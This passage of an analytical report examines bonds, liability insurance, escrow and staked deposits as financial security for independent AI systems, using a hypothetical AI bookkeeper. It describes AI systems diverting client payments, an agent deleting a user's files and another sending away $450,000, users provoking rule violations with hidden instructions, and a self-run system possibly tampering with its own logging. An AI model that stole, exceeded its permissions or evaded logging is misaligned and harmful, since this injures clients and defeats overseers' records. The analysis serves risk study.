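Suppose the bookkeeping system could gain $50,000 by diverting a client's payments, with a 25% chance of detection. The bond must be at least $200,000 for the expected loss to match that gain, but the system owns $100,000. If it posted all of that, the expected loss of the bond would be only $25,000. Firm A could make the $100,000 bond sufficient by raising the chance of detection to 50%. If the system also had to return the $50,000 when caught, a $150,000 bond would be enough at the original 25%.

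Good pay can take the place of part of the bond. In the model that Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, set out, a worker who is caught loses both the bond and the job. If the job pays w and the worker could earn r elsewhere, the condition for honesty becomes

p × (b + w − r) ≥ g

If the system earned $100,000 more at firm A than it could elsewhere, its $100,000 bond would therefore be enough. But a system that could move to firm B at the same pay would lose no pay by leaving firm A. The freedom to change principals removes this part of the deterrent, unless firm B can find out why the system left.

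Taken literally, the formula implies that employers should spend almost nothing on watching their workers and demand enormous bonds. Dickens and colleagues point out that real employers spend heavily on monitoring and hardly ever ask for a bond. Workers' lack of cash does not fully explain this, because employers could at least ask for as large a bond as workers can afford. Lack of cash would better explain why a new AI system with no assets did not post a bond.

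Dickens and colleagues put more weight on the law and on ideas of fairness. English and American courts refuse to enforce a forfeit that far exceeds the loss. If firm A lost the $50,000 that the system diverted, a court would probably treat a forfeit of $200,000 as an unenforceable penalty. Honest workers may also resent being asked for a bond and do less for their employer. It is unclear whether AI systems would react the same way.

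An ordinary surety bond avoids the legal difficulty by paying only the actual loss, but that also means it doesn't satisfy the formula. If caught, the system would owe the surety $50,000 plus costs. With a 25% chance of detection, its expected cost would be little more than $12,500, so the theft would still be profitable, however rich the system was. Legislators could permit a larger forfeit. In some places, a contractor who wins a public building contract and then backs out already forfeits the whole bond it posted with its bid, whatever the public body lost.

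### False accusations

An employer who can keep a worker's bond has a reason to accuse the worker falsely. With $200,000 at stake, firm A might gain more by falsely claiming a theft than the system could gain by stealing.

Paying the forfeited money to a third party does not solve this. Baseball teams fine their players and give the proceeds to charity, but Dickens and colleagues observe that an employer with that power could still threaten a worker with forfeiture unless the worker accepted lower pay or worse conditions. They also doubt that a neutral adjudicator, the usual proposed remedy, could judge accurately whether someone had worked hard enough. Bookkeeping leaves better evidence, but the accuser would hold most of it. A deposit held on a shared ledger would also need reliable evidence.

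Dickens and colleagues also doubt that fear of false accusations is the main reason bonds are rare. If it were, they would expect large firms with good reputations to be able to demand bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but large firms pay more.

A surety investigates claims before it pays, but it also considers its own finances. When the bonded party is rich, the surety can pay a doubtful claim and recover the money from that party. US courts will generally enforce the bonded party's agreement to repay the surety even if the claim was invalid, provided that the surety acted in good faith. A contractor who wants the surety to fight a claim must typically deposit enough money to cover it, and the bookkeeping system could not make that deposit for a $1,000,000 claim.

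But the surety would bear nine-tenths of that claim, so it would probably contest the claim without being asked. This would protect the system against false accusations better than the system's own rights under the agreement. The surety's share of the loss would also give it a reason to resist valid claims, and firm A might wait a long time for its money.

### Evidence from human workers

The closest evidence on whether security would persuade anyone to hire an AI system concerns people with criminal records, whom many employers also regard as a risk. Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2022), in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, ran an experiment with a US staffing platform that fills short, entry-level jobs. In March and April 2020, 1,095 hiring managers at 913 businesses told the platform whether they would accept workers with criminal records. The managers did not know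 they were in a study, and their answers could affect who could take the jobs they offered.

The researchers randomly assigned each business a wage subsidy, ranging from nothing to 100%, and a level of insurance against theft and safety incidents, ranging from $1,000 to $5 million. With neither, 39% of businesses would accept workers with a criminal record. Cover of up to $5,000 raised this to 51%. Cover of $100,000 or $5 million raised it a few points more, but that difference could have been chance.

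Wage subsidies were a much more expensive way to get the same result. Even when the platform offered to pay the entire wage, only 54% of businesses agreed. Cullen and colleagues treat the $5,000 cover as equivalent to an 80% subsidy, or to a 50% subsidy in their more cautious cost comparison. A 50% subsidy would cost about $60 per worker per day, while the insurance would cost $5 to $25 if the daily chance of a $5,000 loss is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200.

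A single earlier job with good reviews raised acceptance to 50%, about as much as the insurance did. An AI system with no history might therefore gain as much from a short trial as from a bond, at least where a trial would reveal the risk. Three months of tidy accounts, for example, would be little evidence about a 1% annual chance of a serious error.

The experiment has several limitations. Only about 14% of the managers the platform contacted took part, and roughly half the businesses still refused when offered cover. The result for $5,000 of cover narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The jobs were temporary and the feared losses were mostly small. The platform would have paid for any harm and the workers would have owed it nothing, so this was insurance for employers, with no indemnity agreement. The experiment measured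 willingness to hire and did not test whether insured workers behaved differently.

The platform still acted on the results. It began offering cover of up to $1 million, and by August 2021 it had opened more than 12,000 jobs to people with criminal records, though this is the number of jobs available, not the number of people hired.

The US government has run a similar scheme since 1966, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *Federal Bonding Program*. It provides fidelity bonds, which protect an employer against theft, forgery and embezzlement by an employee, for people who cannot get commercial ones. The bonds cover the first six months of a job, have no deductible, and are free to both employer and worker, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Bonding Program*. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Bonding Program Overview* puts the usual coverage at $5,000 and the maximum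 at $25,000. The worker signs no form, according to the Oklahoma Employment Security Commission, and so makes no promise to repay.

The Department of Labor reports 70,000 bonds and a 99% success rate, which the Oregon department says means that only 1% of bonded workers proved dishonest. At that rate, claims on a $5,000 bond would average at most about $50. The managers in the experiment valued their insurance as if there were a 1.9% chance of a $5,000 loss every working day. The two kinds of cover differ, and the 1% figure may be low partly because employers choose whom to bond and don't report every theft. But the gap is so wide that the managers probably overestimated the danger or paid for peace of mind.

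Few employers use the federal bonds, even though the bonds are free. Cullen and colleagues found that the program issued only 1,691 in the most recent year, and they suggest that employers may not know about the program or may find it hard to navigate.

According to the Idaho Department of Labor's *Federal Bonding*, the job must come with a W-2, the US tax form for employees, so an AI bookkeeper would not qualify. The bonds also exclude poor workmanship, so they would cover a bookkeeper who stole from firm A but not one who made an honest mistake in its accounts. If a government extended the scheme to AI systems with cover of $1,000,000 a bond, a 1% claim rate could cost it $10,000 a bond instead of $50.

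## Liability insurance for AI systems

A liability insurer, unlike a surety, has to pay claims from its premiums. To set a premium for an AI system, the insurer must estimate how often the system will do harm and how much each accident will cost.

### Pricing the bookkeeping system

To price a policy, insurers first multiply the expected number of claims a year (frequency) by the average payment (severity). For the bookkeeping system, a 1% chance each year of a $1,000,000 loss gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The premium also has to cover the insurer's staff, brokers and profit. If those take 30 cents of every premium dollar, the system pays $10,000 / 0.7, or about $14,300 a year.

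The premium also depends on the policy's terms. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the insured pays. A $50,000 deductible cuts the premium by 5% and puts half of the system's $100,000 at risk, so the system still has some reason to check its work. A limit of $500,000 halves the premium, but it also halves what the victims get from the insurer. Exclusions remove whole kinds of loss from coverage, such as theft by the insured.

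The 1% is itself a guess. Suppose the insurer thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%.

| Annual chance of a $1,000,000 error | Expected payout | Premium including expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2,000 | $2,900 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $14,300 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $71,400 |
| Equal weight on all three | $20,700 | $29,500 |

Not knowing the rate doubles the premium, even before the insurer adds a margin for caution. The high estimate is $40,000 above the middle one, while the low estimate is only $8,000 below it, so the average is higher than the middle estimate. Most insurers would also add a margin, because an insurer that charges for a 1% rate when the true rate is 5% loses money on every such policy until it notices.

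The developer, or the system itself, may know the rate better than the insurer. A system that knows its rate is 0.2% would have to pay $29,500, almost fifteen times its expected claims, and would rather go uninsured. The remaining customers then average 3%, the premium rises, and those at 1% leave too. Economists call this adverse selection. Compulsory insurance stops safe systems from refusing cover but makes them subsidise careless ones, and some safe systems would give up worthwhile work.

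Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, outline how an insurer might narrow the range. The insurer would use tests of the system and records of its use to estimate the expected loss, adjust that estimate for the system's safeguards and the industry it works in, and add a charge for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly translates an agent's observed behaviour and its customers' exposure into the loss figures a contract needs.

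### Why a claims record goes out of date

A clean record can greatly reduce the payout an insurer expects. Suppose an insurer has seen 100 independent years of AI bookkeeping without a serious error. If the rate of serious errors were 5% a year, the chance of such a record would be about 6 in 1,000, so the insurer can almost rule that rate out. If it began with equal weight on the three rates in the table, its expected payout falls from $20,700 to about $4,700.

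When the developer retrains the model, an insurer that cannot tell how closely the new version resembles the old one is back at $20,700. Human bookkeepers change too, but rarely all at once. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. They conclude that insurers cannot follow their usual practice of starting with low limits and raising them as claims data arrives, because the data would always describe an earlier generation of systems.

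Severity is hard to estimate as well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, compares an $812 (Canadian) loss from an Air Canada chatbot's false answer with a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But these events differ so much that comparing them exaggerates how hard it is to estimate severity for any one occupation. For example, an insurer can roughly estimate the most a bookkeeper's errors could cost from the size of the accounts and of the loans that depend on them.

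Tests can partly replace data from past claims, since an insurer can rerun them on each new version of a model. They work less well when the insurer can't examine the model. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which found that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restricted access to their strongest models and public tests had become too easy.

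### One fault and a thousand claims

Insurance works because customers rarely all have accidents in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 bookkeeping systems for $1,000,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a given year. If they fail independently, the insurer should expect ten claims a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 600. With $10 million in premiums and another $10 million in reserve, it could nearly always pay. If investors want a 5% annual return on that reserve, the reserve costs $500 a policy each year.

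Suppose instead that all 1,000 systems are copies of one model, and that a single fault makes them fail together. The expected payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs another $990 million in reserve, which costs $49,500 a policy. The premium before expenses rises from $10,500 to $59,500, although no system has become more likely to fail. Selling more policies doesn't help, because each new copy adds $1 million to what the insurer owes in the bad year.

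A claim-free record is also weaker evidence of low risk when the insured AI systems are copies of one another. A hundred copies that work for one year without a claim provide 100 years of evidence about errors that copies make independently, but only one year of evidence about events that could make them all fail at once, such as a change in tax law.

Real systems would fall between the two cases, since clients' books differ and a fault might affect only some of them. A large insurer can also offset losses on AI policies with income from insuring houses and ships. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could bear catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, which would be enough to cover a thousand bookkeepers failing together. But claims on 100,000 copies with the same cover could reach $100 billion. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the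 large models on which AI agents run, so many agents could share a fault.

Insurers can protect themselves by excluding losses that arise from failures at the companies that supply the models, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. That may suit a company that uses an AI agent, because it would still be covered for its own bad instructions and careless settings. But an AI bookkeeping system with its own policy would lose most of its cover, because nearly every mistake it makes is a failure of its model.

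### What insurers sell in late 2026

In March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from ordinary policies that cover the risk without mentioning it or charging for it, which insurers call silent cover. CSIS notes that the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider worries about insuring AI exaggerated, partly because insurers already pay some AI claims under ordinary policies.

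A few insurers sell policies written for AI. CSIS describes most of the policies in the table. The newest, from the cyber insurer Cowbell, goes on sale on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

| Seller | Customers | What the cover is for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Businesses with a defined use of AI | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate |
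| Armilla | Businesses exposed to AI failures | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, breaches of regulations |
| Testudo | Medium and large businesses using generative AI | Lawsuits, if the claim arrives while the policy is in force |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Businesses whose agents meet its AIUC-1 standard | Failures of those agents |
| AXA XL (an addition to its cyber policy) | Businesses developing or deploying their own models | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act |
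| Cowbell | Small and medium US businesses using AI agents | The business's own losses and claims by others after an "AI Incident" |

AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer and Armilla up to $25 million. Either would be more than enough for one bookkeeper but not for a leading developer. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI could obtain only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

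In the bookkeeping case, the policy's terms matter more than its limits. Cowbell's definition of an AI Incident includes inaccurate output, and the policy may pay to correct the output and notify the people who received it, which would help firm A repair its books. But Insurance Journal's examples of third-party claims are discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The bank's loss on a bad loan is none of these, so the bank would need to read the full wording before relying on the policy.

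Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. A non-admitted insurer operates outside a state's ordinary licensing system, which gives it more freedom over wording and price. But if it fails, the state funds that pay failed insurers' claims generally do not protect its customers. A legislature that made insurance compulsory for AI systems would have to decide whether such a policy met the requirement.

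### Which insurers exclude AI

Ordinary insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The filers include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine and W.R. Berkley. Some may never use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. In Britain, some insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In September, McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that the insurer CFC had added such wording to its intellectual property policy.

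Many of the American filings use templates from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers. One template, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An error in firm A's accounts causes no bodily injury or property damage, so this exclusion would hardly affect the bookkeeping case.

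Berkley's exclusion applies to errors-and-omissions insurance, which professionals buy against claims of bad work, and to policies for company directors. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) quotes a definition of AI broad enough to include almost any system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content or decisions. According to CSIS, the wording Berkley filed covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accountant could lose cover just because a client claimed that AI was involved. Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, points out that courts read exclusions narrowly and that customers can negotiate. But negotiation would not make such a policy useful to an AI bookkeeper, because all of its work uses AI.

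### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC sells insurance only to businesses whose agents pass its own standard, AIUC-1. Limebear describes the process in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds AIUC-1 certification. The standard has 51 requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC runs thousands of simulated incidents against the working system, looking for false answers, leaked data and unsafe use of connected tools. An auditor then reviews the evidence, including the company's policies and its plans for failures. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and the audit every year.

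Quarterly testing partly solves the problem of retrained models, although a developer can change a model several times in a quarter. Rare errors are a bigger difficulty. Suppose the bookkeeping system makes 10,000 entries a year. A 1% annual risk of disaster then means one disastrous entry in a million. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests, but a perfect score on that many ordinary entries would show only that the rate was probably below about one in 2,000. Adversarial tests concentrate on likely weak points, so they reveal more than a random sample of the same size, but converting their results into an annual accident rate requires knowing how often those situations arise in real work.

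AIUC developed the standard, and it also accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and provides the insurance. Its early investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025), so one of its backers has an interest in a company whose models AIUC may have to assess. However, somebody loses money if the tests are too easy, as Stan (2026) notes in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, about a coding platform whose customers receive cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. She adds that the insurance makes someone responsible for the cost by contract but doesn't settle who is legally at fault.

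### Who the insured is

None of these policies names an AI system as the insured. The customer is always a business, except in the case of a household policy for domestic humanoid robots, which its sellers call the first in Britain (O’Hanlon, 2026, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*). ElevenLabs advertises that its voice agents can now be insured "just like any other employee". The comparison is fair, but an employer buys and owns the policy that covers what its employees do.

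AI systems have no liability insurance of their own, and the law explains this better than insurers' caution does. An AI system cannot owe damages, so it has no liability to insure. Companies remain liable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by pointing out that it acted autonomously.

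If the law let AI systems owe damages, an insurer would have to decide what it was insuring. A policy on "the bookkeeping system" might cover one running copy, every copy with the same memory, or anything built on the same model, and these would have very different prices. Existing policies would also need new definitions. CSIS mentions advice to corporate security officers to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user", because a policy that limits the term to employees and contractors might not cover a rogue agent.

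An A-corp would avoid much of this trouble, because the policyholder would be a registered company, which insurers already deal with. The insurer would still have to find out which models ran the company and when they changed.

### Insurers as private regulators

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers would make AI systems safer as well as pay for their accidents. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Anat Lior as arguing that insurance can reward safer design while ensuring that victims receive compensation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers can require customers to meet a safety standard, audit or monitor them, charge safer ones less, and refuse some claims from those who break the rules.

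In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all work for AIUC, cite the precedent of the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. In a longer report with colleagues, they add that insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and that US workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after insurance for injured workers became compulsory. Technology and safety practices also improved in those years, so insurance can explain only part of the fall.

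Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers are a much weaker substitute for government safety rules than such stories suggest. Cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI, supports their argument. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had enforced their security requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransom payments, insurers may even have financed the criminals. An insurer with 50 bookkeeping policies could be just as lax and lose little at first. If each policy had a 1% chance of a claim per year, the insurer would expect only one claim every two years, and in the meantime it could win customers from a stricter rival.

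Trout replies that insurers can require a precaution even when they cannot price it, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication. He also argues that a premium that ignores how careful each company is still discourages activities that are not worth their risk. This second argument concedes a lot, because in Shavell's model insurance improves care only when the insurer can observe it. CSIS argues instead that cyber insurers failed because they could not observe their customers' security, so governments should license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

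Under current proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against this and for compulsory insurance instead. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it has to pay if its judgment is wrong.

Copying an AI system may give insurers more reason to inspect it, although it also makes insurance more expensive. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $100,000 and leads to a fix that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.9%. For one AI bookkeeper with $1,000,000 of cover, the fix saves the insurer only $1,000 a year, so no insurer would pay for the inspection. For 1,000 copies, the same inspection saves $1,000,000 a year, whereas 1,000 human bookkeepers would have to be inspected separately. But if ten insurers each cover 100 copies, each saves only $100,000 a year and would prefer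 that another insurer paid for the inspection. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share the cost of such research for much the same reason.

Even a diligent insurer cares only about the losses it has to pay. If a policy's limit is $1,000,000, the insurer has no financial reason to stop a $1,000,000 loss from growing to $10,000,000.

### Losses larger than any policy

Some losses would exceed what an AI system, its developer and their insurers could pay together. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to deal with uninsurable catastrophes. Courts would award these damages after smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes, because nobody could collect them after a real one.

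For example, suppose a developer's practice creates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, and the developer and its insurers could pay only $10 billion. The unpaid $90 billion has an expected cost of $9 million a year. If the same practice also causes a visible near miss once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $90 million for each near miss would make the developer bear that expected cost.

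A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and opposing experts might differ by a factor of a hundred. American law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and a near miss may do little harm to compensate. A system with $100,000 also could not pay a large award without insurance. That is a reason to combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance, but some US states do not let insurers pay punitive damages. The insurer Cowbell offers to cover them only where the law permits.

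Nuclear power offers a different model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides liability for US reactor accidents into layers. Since January 2024, each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Owners are not liable beyond that, and Congress would decide how to compensate victims for the rest.

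CSIS reports that the AIUC-led group has sketched an AI version of the nuclear insurance scheme, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS favours layers of this kind because they put the industry's money at risk before the government's. But it notes that reactors are few, in known locations and under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. Unlike reactors, AI systems that choose whom they work for could also leave their developers, so a pool would need a rule about who contributes for them after they leave.

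Governments have also backed private insurers against terrorism losses, through Pool Re in Britain from 1993 and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in the United States from 2002. The AIUC-led group warns that the American scheme is in practice a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. The same could happen with AI if developers and insurers expected taxpayers to cover the worst losses free of charge.

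A government would also have to define in advance which event triggers payment. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion because the insurers called the attack an act of war. They settled only in January 2024. A fault that appeared in thousands of companies' accounts over several months could lead to a longer dispute, starting with whether it was one event or thousands.

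### What a compulsory policy would leave unpaid

Suppose the law requires every AI bookkeeper to carry $1,000,000 of liability insurance. If an error costs firm A and the bank $1,500,000, the insurer pays $1,000,000 and the system can contribute its own $100,000, leaving $400,000 unpaid.

The victims may also have no legal claim, for example because a negligence rule applies and the system took due care. Many US courts limit which lenders can sue an accountant over carelessly prepared accounts, and they might limit the bank's right to sue in the same way. A legislature could avoid both problems by requiring insurance that pays for the loss itself, regardless of fault, but the premium would be higher.

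Liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm too. If the system diverted a client's payments, the insurer would probably refuse the claim. Lawmakers could require the insurer to pay the victim anyway and let it recover the money from the system, as Britain often does with motor insurance. The insurer would then, like a surety, have a claim against a party that owns $100,000.

Many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so an otherwise valid claim can fail if firm A finds the error after the system has moved to firm B and the policy has ended.

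The largest shortfall would occur if many copies failed at once. If 1,000 clients each lost $1,000,000 and the insurer had $20 million, each would receive $20,000, even though every system had complied with the law.

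## Escrow, staked deposits and companies that hold an AI system's assets

An insurer may not have enough money if a thousand claims arrive together. Escrow avoids this problem because somebody hands over the money before the work starts. If 1,000 AI bookkeepers each had $1,000,000 in escrow and they all failed at once, every client could collect in full.

The drawback of escrow is that the money sits idle. Suppose the depositor could earn an extra 5% a year by using $1,000,000 elsewhere. The deposit then costs $50,000 a year in lost earnings, on top of the $10,000 it pays out on average. An insurer's reserve costs only $500 a year per policy if the 1,000 bookkeepers' errors are independent, but $49,500 if they could all fail together. Escrow is therefore much more expensive than insurance for ordinary accidents, but only slightly more expensive for faults that copies share.

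### Who deposits, who holds and who decides

Suppose the bookkeeping system deposits its $100,000 with a bank before it starts work for firm A. The bank must pay firm A if both sides tell it to, or if a court or arbitrator finds the system liable. A year after the job ends, the bank returns whatever is left to the system. The bank does not decide disputes, and unlike a surety, it adds no money of its own. The deposit only ensures that the system cannot spend or hide the $100,000 during a dispute.

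Any escrow agreement has to specify who deposits the money, who holds it, what triggers payment, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and when the balance goes back. The trigger causes most of the problems. If payment depends on a lawsuit over firm A's accounts, for example, the case could take years, and the AI system could not use its money in the meantime.

A program on a shared ledger (a "smart contract") can hold money in escrow in place of a bank. Many computers keep the ledger jointly, so no single party can alter it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deposits payment for a computing task. A second agent does the task and submits a mathematical proof that it has finished. The program checks the proof and pays the second agent, so neither agent has to trust the other.

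Most work leaves no such proof. A program cannot check whether the invoices behind firm A's accounts were real, so someone has to report this to it, and its decision is only as reliable as that report. Xu lists this as an unsolved research problem.

### A reserve that pays out automatically

The escrow that Hua and colleagues built avoids the problem by covering only rules that a program can check from a log. They call it Verifiable Agent Insurance, although nobody pays a premium or pools risk. The company that runs the agent deposits all the money.

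The provider first registers a promise consisting of a rule, its settings, a fixed payout and a reserve. In one example, an email assistant may write only to listed addresses, each violation pays 0.1 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum ledger), and the reserve is 1 ETH. The ledger stores digital fingerprints of the rule and its settings, so the provider cannot quietly weaken them later.

While the agent works, recording software logs each use of an outside tool, such as sending an email, with its inputs and result. After every entry, the software signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user. The provider keeps the log because it may contain private data, but if anyone later altered it, it would no longer match the user's fingerprint. The software also signs an announcement before each action, so the provider cannot let the agent act and then leave the action out of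 the log.

A user who notices a violation files a claim and deposits a bond. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who runs the rule on it. If the log shows a violation, the program pays the user and returns the bond. If it doesn't, the provider gets the bond. If the provider sends no log, or one that doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins automatically.

Hua and colleagues filed 16 trial claims on a live network, with payouts worth far less than a cent. In two of them, the agent wrote a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider deleted the log entry for it before the log's fingerprint reached the ledger. The claim succeeded only in the trial where the user held a signed fingerprint. Recording a session cost less than one cent, so nearly all of the scheme's cost comes from the idle reserve.

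The example reserve of 1 ETH funds ten payouts of 0.1 ETH. The program funds claims in the order users file them, so an eleventh claimant has to wait until somebody adds money. If one fault affects many users on the same day, the first ten to file use up the reserve and the rest may get nothing. A freight broker's bond generally gives each claimant a proportionate share instead. The provider chooses the size of the reserve, and the prototype does not tie it to the number of sessions.

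### How many violations it finds

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They then improved the records for two of them, for example by having the agent request permission through a form instead of in conversation.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Found with ordinary records | Found with better records | False alarms with better records |
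|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (agents face hidden malicious instructions) | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not retested | 16 of 194 clean runs |
| τ³-bench (airline and retail customer service) | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench (office tasks) | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

With ordinary records, the false-alarm rate was 6.7%. The overall detection rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, where the rules mostly had to detect a message or payment to an unapproved recipient. Bookkeeping under a client's written policies probably resembles the customer-service tests more. In those tests, the system missed four in five violations before the records were improved, and it still missed 110 afterward. Catching 81 of those 110 would have required knowing whether something the agent told the customer had any basis in what the customer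 had said or the tools had returned. A false entry in firm A's books could be hard to catch for the same reason.

These figures are approximate because a majority vote of three AI models determined which customer-service and office runs contained violations. The results matched human annotators' judgments in 51 of 60 sampled runs.

If real violations are rare, as they may be, the 7.4% false-alarm rate could make most payouts undeserved. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of 10,000 sessions, and users file a claim for every session. At the overall rates, the verifier would confirm about 80 of the 100 real violations, but it would also uphold about 730 claims from the 9,900 clean sessions, so nine out of ten payouts would be undeserved. At the rates from the customer-service tests, about three-quarters would be. A provider could rewrite a rule that kept failing, but only by registering a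 new promise.

The claimant's bond discourages users from filing claims at random. If 7.4% of random claims on clean sessions won a payout of 0.1 ETH, filing them would be profitable unless the bond was more than about 0.008 ETH. But the bond does not deter a user who can tell which sessions the rule will wrongly flag. In one case, the rule flagged a session because a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address, which was not on the approved list. Anyone who understood the rule could cause the same false alarm on purpose.

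### What the reserve would cover in the bookkeeping case

Firm A could ask for promises that its bookkeeper will pay only approved accounts and will get permission before any payment above $10,000. If the system diverted a client's payment to itself, the log would show the wrong recipient. The reserve would cover this kind of deliberate harm, which liability insurance usually excludes.

An honest error is harder to catch. Suppose the system records a customer's advance payment for next year's work as this year's revenue. The log entry is authorised and the amount is right. The correct year for the revenue may depend on how one reads the contract, and Hua and colleagues leave out rules that need interpretation.

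Logs can also omit the effects of an action. In one of the nine incidents that Hua and colleagues review, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol mishandled a file path and deleted the contents of a user's home directory with a single command. Even if a rule had required approval for the exact command, the log would not have shown which files the command would delete.

The payout is the same however much harm the violation does. In the trial it was 0.1 ETH, or roughly $250 to $300 at the exchange rate implied by the fees, whether the misdirected email contained a lunch order or the company payroll. Hua and colleagues have not worked out how providers should set payouts and reserves.

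A dishonest provider could also empty the reserve before users claimed, by finding a reliable way to make its own agent break a rule, doing so in sessions it had opened itself, and collecting the payouts. Ten such sessions would empty the example reserve. Hua and colleagues point out that everyone could see the empty reserve, so the provider could do this only once before losing its reputation. That would do little to deter a provider that is about to close anyway. A user could also try to collect payouts by using hidden instructions to make the agent break a rule, because the scheme pays for violations that the user provoked.

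Because the provider posts the money, a successful claim takes nothing from the AI system. An independent system could in principle act as its own provider and deposit its own funds. But Hua and colleagues assume that the agent cannot alter the recording software or forge a user's approval. A system that ran itself might be able to do both, so somebody else would have to run the recording software.

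### Agents that stake their own money

Xu proposes that AI agents post their own cryptocurrency as collateral for the damage they might do. Agents with poor records would have to post more. At first the human creator or operator would be liable, and insurance and staked deposits would gradually take over.

People and companies that help run the Ethereum ledger already routinely stake at least 32 ETH each. The network automatically takes part of this deposit if they sign two conflicting versions of the record, which is known as slashing. Slashing works well here because the two signatures are complete proof of the offence. The penalty rises when many participants offend around the same time, and can reach the whole deposit. A similar rule for AI bookkeepers would penalise them more heavily when copies of one model failed together, which might encourage clients and developers to use different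 models. But Ethereum destroys most of the forfeited money, so its slashing deters offenders without compensating anyone.

There is much less evidence of AI agents staking their own money to protect clients. Xu names no working example. Hua and colleagues' scheme and Recourse, a similar one they discuss, both use providers' deposits. Some agents already control money, with mixed results. Hua and colleagues cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. It could not have sent tokens that were locked in a stake.

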